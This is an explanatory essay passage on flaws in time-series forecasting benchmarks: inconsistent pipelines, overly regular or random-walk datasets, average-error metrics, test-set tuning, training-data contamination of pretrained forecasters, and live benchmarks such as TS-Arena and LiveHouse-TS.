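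The best direct evidence supports a narrower claim, that a common pipeline can expose errors in earlier comparisons. Shao and colleagues collected published results on the PEMS04 data for Graph WaveNet, a 2019 traffic forecaster. The reported mean absolute errors ranged from 19.36 to 28.15, even though every paper used the last 12 readings to predict the next 12 and the model's code was public. In BasicTS+ the model's error was 18.80, 33% below the worst published figure. Shao and colleagues trace such gaps to differences in normalisation, in the treatment of abnormal values during training, and in the code for the metrics.

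These gaps changed conclusions. The paper on StemGNN, a newer model, is one of five that reported an error of 25.45 for Graph WaveNet. In BasicTS+, StemGNN's error is 22.98, which is lower than that figure but 22% higher than Graph WaveNet's error in the same test. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain StemGNN's worse result, because Shao and colleagues tuned the models until they at least matched the results in their original papers.

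Publishing a better protocol has evidently not been enough to make everyone use it. Qiu and colleagues warned about dropped test windows in 2024 and released TFB, a free program that avoids the problem. Ait Yahia and colleagues found that several forecasting projects still had the fault in their default code in September 2026. There is no comparison group, so nobody can say how many more projects would have had it without TFB.

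## What can go wrong once a field shares a benchmark?

When a field settles on one benchmark, any fault in the benchmark affects every paper that uses it. Long-horizon forecasting is the best-documented case, because most of its papers since Informer (2021) have tested models on the same few datasets.

### Data that are too regular, or not regular at all

Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking SOTA*, argue that most of the nine usual datasets are too regular to show whether a new network is any good. A regular series is roughly the sum of two parts:

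$$X(t) = P(t) + T(t), \qquad P(t) = P(t+w)$$

Here $P$ repeats every $w$ steps and $T$ is the slower trend. Electricity use and road traffic follow a daily cycle, which continues unchanged from the training period into the test period. A method that copies the cycle and adjusts for the trend gets most of the forecast right, so a larger model can add little.

Their main evidence comes from the four ETT datasets, where they compare recent neural networks with autoregression, a statistical method from 1951 that predicts each value as a weighted sum of recent ones. The table gives mean squared errors from their results, averaged over the four usual horizons. TTM is a small pretrained forecaster, and CALF adapts a language model to forecasting.

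| | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | ETTm1 | ETTm2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | **0.395** | 0.339 | 0.357 | 0.255 |
| TTM (2024) | 0.403 | **0.332** | **0.340** | **0.252** |
| TimeMixer++ (2025) | 0.419 | 0.339 | 0.369 | 0.269 |
| CALF (2025) | 0.433 | 0.350 | 0.396 | 0.281 |
| iTransformer (2024) | 0.454 | 0.383 | 0.410 | 0.288 |

Autoregression beats CALF and iTransformer on all four datasets, and TTM's largest lead over it is 5%. The comparison somewhat favors autoregression, because Saqur and colleagues copied the Transformers' scores from another paper. They list PatchTST's error on ETTh1 at 96 steps as 0.460, whereas Brigato and colleagues got 0.380 after tuning, which is still worse than autoregression's 0.357. Newer methods do improve on autoregression somewhat. Sun and colleagues' small network averages an error of about 0.337 on ETTm1, 6% below autoregression's, if the two set-ups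 match.

The exchange-rate data have the opposite fault, because there is almost nothing in them to predict. Daily exchange rates behave much like a *random walk*, in which each day adds an unpredictable change $\varepsilon$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$y_{t+h} = y_t + \varepsilon_{t+1} + \dots + \varepsilon_{t+h}$$

*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) explains that the best forecast of an exchange rate for any future day is today's value, because nobody can foresee the changes. The expected squared error of this forecast is $h\sigma^2$ at day $h$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the daily change, and it averages $\sigma^2(H+1)/2$ over a horizon of $H$ days. The error at 720 days should therefore be about 7.4 times the error at 96 days. In tests by Sun and colleagues, the best method on these data was a separate linear model for each currency, with errors of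 0.0765 at 96 days and 0.549 at 720 days, a ratio of 7.2. Repeating the last value gave an error of 0.081 at 96 days in experiments by Zeng and colleagues, so the best method's error was only about 6% lower, even with an input window chosen by test score.

A model can score well and still lose to a forecast that repeats the last value. In *Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals* (2026), the best machine-learning models explained 84% to 92% of the variation in the exchange rate, but this no-change forecast explained more at every horizon. *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* (2026) found that linear regression beat the no-change forecast, also called the random walk, on the same currency pair by a modest but statistically significant margin, while four tree-based methods did not. A paper that omits this baseline cannot show any skill on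 exchange rates, and the essay *Time series benchmarks are broken* (2024) lists iTransformer and Autoformer among the papers that omit it.

Saqur and colleagues want every paper to include simple and classical methods, and they want data with sudden breaks and changing volatility. Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead balance the types of series in *QUITOBENCH*. They score each series from 0 to 1 on the strength of its trend, the strength of its daily cycle and its *forecastability*, a measure of how regular the signal is. Splitting each score at 0.4 gives eight types. In GIFT-Eval, 50.7% of the series belong to the type that is weak on all three measures. In the collection that most papers use, which includes ETT, Electricity, Traffic and Weather, one strongly seasonal type makes up 65.8% or 76.2% of the series (the paper gives both figures).

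QuitoBench has 1,290 series, about 160 of each type, from records of traffic to applications on the Chinese payment platform Alipay. Crossformer, trained on these data, had the best average rank of ten models (2.86), ahead of the pretrained Chronos-2 (3.36). Networks trained on the data led when models saw 96 steps of history, and pretrained ones led when they saw 576 or more. Repeating the value from the same point in the previous seasonal cycle gave more than twice Crossformer's error, as did exponential smoothing, a classical method.

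On these data, at least, the advantage of modern networks is real. But the comparison leaves out autoregression, the old method that did so well on ETT. All the series also come from one company, and equal shares of eight types are only one possible mix. Someone whose series are nearly all seasonal would learn more from the results for seasonal series than from the balanced average.

### An average that becomes the goal

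In *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto argue that fixed horizons and average errors made forecasting papers comparable, but scoring well on them has become the aim of the research. Authors know readers will look for the lowest error in the table, so they design models to produce it, whether or not a forecaster would want the result.

The metric can give a less useful forecast a better score. Suppose a town's demand will rise by 10 megawatts on either Tuesday or Wednesday, with equal probability. The table gives the sum of squared errors over the two days.

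| Forecast rise | If it comes on Tuesday | If it comes on Wednesday | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 on Tuesday, 0 on Wednesday | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| 5 on both days | 50 | 50 | **50** |

The flat forecast wins, although it never warns the operator to have 10 megawatts ready.

Averaging forecast error over the whole horizon also hides where a model fails. One model may be moderately accurate for all 100 steps while another is excellent for the first 20 and useless afterwards, yet both have the same average error. The essay *Time series benchmarks are broken* uses a similar pair of forecasts to argue for showing how the error grows as the forecast reaches further ahead, alongside the error from repeating the last value.

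The same essay describes a benchmark with the wrong task. In Europe, an auction at about noon sets the price of electricity for each hour of the following day. Traders need a forecast before the auction, covering the 24 hours that start 12 hours later. In the version used to test TimeXer, the model instead makes a new forecast every hour for the next 24 hours. At any time of day, past auctions have already fixed at least half of those prices. A model could therefore top this leaderboard without being useful to traders.

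These are arguments and examples, and nobody has measured how much of the published progress comes from fitting the convention. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto propose judging forecasts by their closeness to the true values, their preservation of trends and seasons, and their usefulness for the decision at hand. They also want papers to show the errors of individual test windows, because a few windows with sudden breaks can dominate an average. But every extra measure gives an author another chance to come first in something. Saqur and colleagues count more than 40 existing accuracy measures and discourage inventing new ones. A benchmark could reduce this problem by fixing a short list of measures for each task before anyone submits results.

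### Choosing settings by the test score

Public test data invite a quieter kind of distortion. A team that tries several look-back windows and reports the one with the lowest test error will report an error that is too low on average, even if all the windows are equally good. Suppose each window's true error is $\mu$, and its measured error varies around that by chance with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the variations are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of $m$ measured errors is on average

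$$\mu - c_m\sigma, \qquad c_2 \approx 0.56,\quad c_5 \approx 1.16,\quad c_{10} \approx 1.54$$

Real windows share the same test months, so their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller. The bias still grows with the number of tries, which gives an advantage to the team with the most computing power.

Sun and colleagues measured the effect by repeating the comparison described earlier, but choosing each model's window on validation data, as a user without future data would have to. The table shows how many of the 28 comparisons each model won and the errors in the case that changed most.

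| | Window picked on test data | Window picked on validation data |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won: small network | 19 | 24 |
| Comparisons won: DUET | 6 | 3 |
| Comparisons won: iTransformer | 3 | 1 |
| Error on ETTh1, 720 steps: small network | 0.436 | 0.436 |
| Error on ETTh1, 720 steps: DUET | 0.450 | 0.523 |
| Error on ETTh1, 720 steps: iTransformer | 0.516 | 0.733 |

iTransformer's error in that case rose by 42%, while the small network's stayed the same. On ETTh2, DUET had won at three of the four horizons, and after the change the small network won at all four. Across all 28 comparisons, DUET's average error went from 1.1% above the small network's to 2.8% above it, so the bias had mostly hidden how sensitive the larger models were to the choice of window.

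The proposed fix is to choose the window on validation data and report the average of several runs. Any team could adopt this now with few extra resources. It also favours its proposers' own network, and Saqur and colleagues warn about fairness rules that benefit the paper introducing them. The rule is still sound, because nobody can tune a forecaster in use on next year's data.

The fix covers only one setting, so a team could still pick the learning rate by test score. A single validation period may also be unusual. Sun and colleagues give the example of choosing an influenza model on data from 2020. Rolling-origin evaluation within the training data is more rigorous, but they think it takes too much computation for most teams. A validation set also doesn't stop researchers from reading each other's test scores. Designers have known for years which ideas lower the error on the same test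 months, and they start their new models from those ideas.

### Models that may have seen the answers

A careful split cannot keep public test series out of a pretrained forecaster's training data. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025, revised to cover work up to January 2026), Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues traced the data used for 22 such models and found 401 datasets. Only 6% of these, about two dozen, had not been used to train any of the models.

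Teams often train models on datasets that other teams use for testing. Developers trained Lag-Llama and Timer on Australian electricity demand data that the Chronos and TimesFM teams used as unseen test data. These overlaps are hard to spot because datasets go by several names. The Portuguese electricity data appear as "Electricity" in two collections and "ECL" in a third, and a dataset called "Elecdemand" is the Australian data divided by 1,000. Other researchers have documented cases in which leakage improved test scores by more than 50%.

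Removing the test series from the training data does not always prevent leakage, because related series can carry the same information. A model trained on data that include the German stock index's fall in March 2020 has learned something about the American index. The table shows mean absolute errors from two experiments on this *indirect leakage*. The first, from 2024, withheld Madrid's metro ridership and trained a model on bus, road and train ridership. In the second, Meyer and colleagues withheld the S&P 500, an index of American shares, and trained small networks on 484 series, including seven other stock indices.

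| Test series | Related series stop before the test | Related series run through the test |
|---|---|---|
| Madrid metro, 2024 | 439 | 248 |
| S&P 500, to 1 May 2020 | 217 | 190 |
| S&P 500, after 1 May 2020 | 108.7 | 108.3 |

The Madrid case is close to the worst possible, since nearly all the training series moved with the metro. The stock experiment is more realistic and shows a smaller effect. The leaking model's error was 12% lower during the crash but no lower afterwards. It did better in eight of ten runs. Both experiments were designed to produce leakage, and Meyer and colleagues say the size of leakage in real pretrained models remains largely unknown.

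#### Does training on later data help?

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on stock returns in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* They used five pretrained forecasters that exist in yearly versions, each trained from scratch on data up to the end of a given year. To forecast returns for 2010, for example, the version trained up to December 2009 is the appropriate choice because it uses no data from the forecast year. The team compared its errors with the average errors of the versions trained up to the end of 2010, 2011 and 2012, giving every version the same past returns as input.

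Among models trained on American shares, the later versions did worse in 18 of 20 comparisons (five models at four horizons). Their error was typically higher by about 6% of the error from forecasting the historical average. Ordinary updating does not explain this, because one more year of data from before the forecast date cut the error by 0.7 points on the same scale, while the next year, which ran past that date, raised it by 5.7 points.

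Simple algebra shows how extra knowledge can hurt. Let $e$ be the honest forecast's error and $d$ the amount by which the later version changes the forecast. The new squared error is

$$(e-d)^2 = e^2 - 2ed + d^2$$

so on average the change helps only if $2\,\overline{ed}$ exceeds $\overline{d^2}$. If the true return is 3% and the honest forecast is 1%, then $e$ is 2. Raising the forecast by 1 point cuts the squared error from 4 to 1. Raising it by 5 points, in the right direction but too far, increases it to 9. The later versions changed their forecasts a great deal, but the changes matched the honest errors too weakly to pay off.

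The result depends on the training data. Training on shares from around the world changed the typical effect on American forecasts to a gain of 1.4 points, while training with additional financial factors led to a loss of 3.6 points. The yearly versions are also trained separately, so the comparison measures the effect of replacing one model with another, not just the effect of the extra data.

The two studies probably differ because of what they asked the models to predict. The stock-index experiment tested models on a single crash that affected every index in the same way. Chen and colleagues tested them on monthly returns over many years, which offer much less to memorise. Together, the studies imply that contamination can move a score in either direction. Chen and colleagues still treat any overlap as a breach of the rules, whether or not it raised the score.

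### Tests on data that do not exist yet

Meyer and colleagues would let developers train on any data but require a benchmark's test data to come from after the latest training date of any model being compared. QuitoBench doesn't meet this condition. Its test period is the summer of 2023, and developers have trained newer models on other series from those weeks. Its own series were private, which ruled out direct overlap with public training data, but they are now public, so developers can also train future models on them.

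Testing on data from after a model's release is the easiest way to ensure that it hasn't trained on the answers. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), a study of the carbon intensity of electricity in nine Nordic zones, scores models on hours after 15 October 2026, when the newest of them came out. It distinguishes this from a live test because the team produced the forecasts after the outcomes were known. The models cannot have trained on those outcomes, but people could still choose settings after seeing them. The study therefore also logs forecasts every night, when most of the 96 hours they cover are still in the future.

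*TS-Arena* (2025) is a platform that enforces this order. At a set time each day, it opens a round, releases the latest 1,000 readings of each series, and accepts forecasts only until the next reading is due, which is 15 minutes later for quarter-hourly data. It scores the forecasts once the forecast period is over. The series are prices, consumption and generation from electricity markets. Prices need extra care because an auction sets them a day ahead. Registration for one round of European prices opens at 14:00 UTC, after the midday auction, so entries are true forecasts only if they start after the last price already set.

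The platform treats each round as a match between every pair of participating models and converts the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. After a year of energy data, established pretrained models had stable ratings, and some newcomers were competitive immediately. The team replays the rounds in 500 random orders to estimate a range for each rating. The range accounts for the order of the rounds but not for which rounds occurred, so it probably understates how much the ratings could differ in another year.

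The newest live benchmark, *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), is broader. It covers 17 datasets in 11 fields, including weather, river flow, cryptocurrency prices and Wikipedia page views, and counts only forecasts issued after a model has joined. Wen, Zhou and colleagues report that pretrained models forecast these new data well without further training, but rank very differently than on older benchmarks. This is a reason to distrust the old rankings, but it doesn't prove that contamination caused the difference, because the live series, horizons and months are also new, and such changes reorder models even without leakage.

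Live tests have drawbacks. The slowest series in LiveHouse-TS, annual economic output, yields one result a year. Two papers written six months apart will have tested on different months, so a reader can compare their models only over the rounds both papers cover. A focused test is quicker to run but narrower. *Impermanent* (2026), for example, scores only forecasts of activity on the software site GitHub.

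### One standard or several?

Mancino and colleagues conclude from their survey of recommender research that a universal dataset, preprocessing pipeline or split is "neither feasible nor desirable". In their view, an experiment compares whole pipelines, because the data, the filters and the split define the task. A method that does poorly under the popular protocol may suit a real service better. They therefore ask researchers to state every step of their protocol and justify it by the intended use, instead of all following the same protocol.

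But as with the recommender filters, disclosure alone doesn't make scores comparable. Mancino and colleagues accept that standard benchmarks and fixed splits are still useful for comparison, and Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto concede that standardisation made forecasting results easier to compare.

Another advantage of an imperfect common test is that its faults are easy to find. Saqur and colleagues could compare autoregression with more than 20 newer models in one table only because so many teams had used the ETT data with the same horizons. If each team had used its own data, critics would have had to investigate every paper separately.

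That defence works for unrepresentative data and narrow metrics, because every model faces the same flawed task and the ranking is at least true of that task. It fails for contamination and tuning on test data, which give some models an advantage over others even though the shared dataset makes the comparison look fair.

A field can have several standards without going back to one per paper. In the earlier invented example without released code, a single protocol took 320 hours of work and 50 separate ones took 16,000. Five protocols, one for each main use, would take 640, because researchers would have to get each baseline working only once. Each new paper would also need 40 more hours to run its own method five times instead of once.
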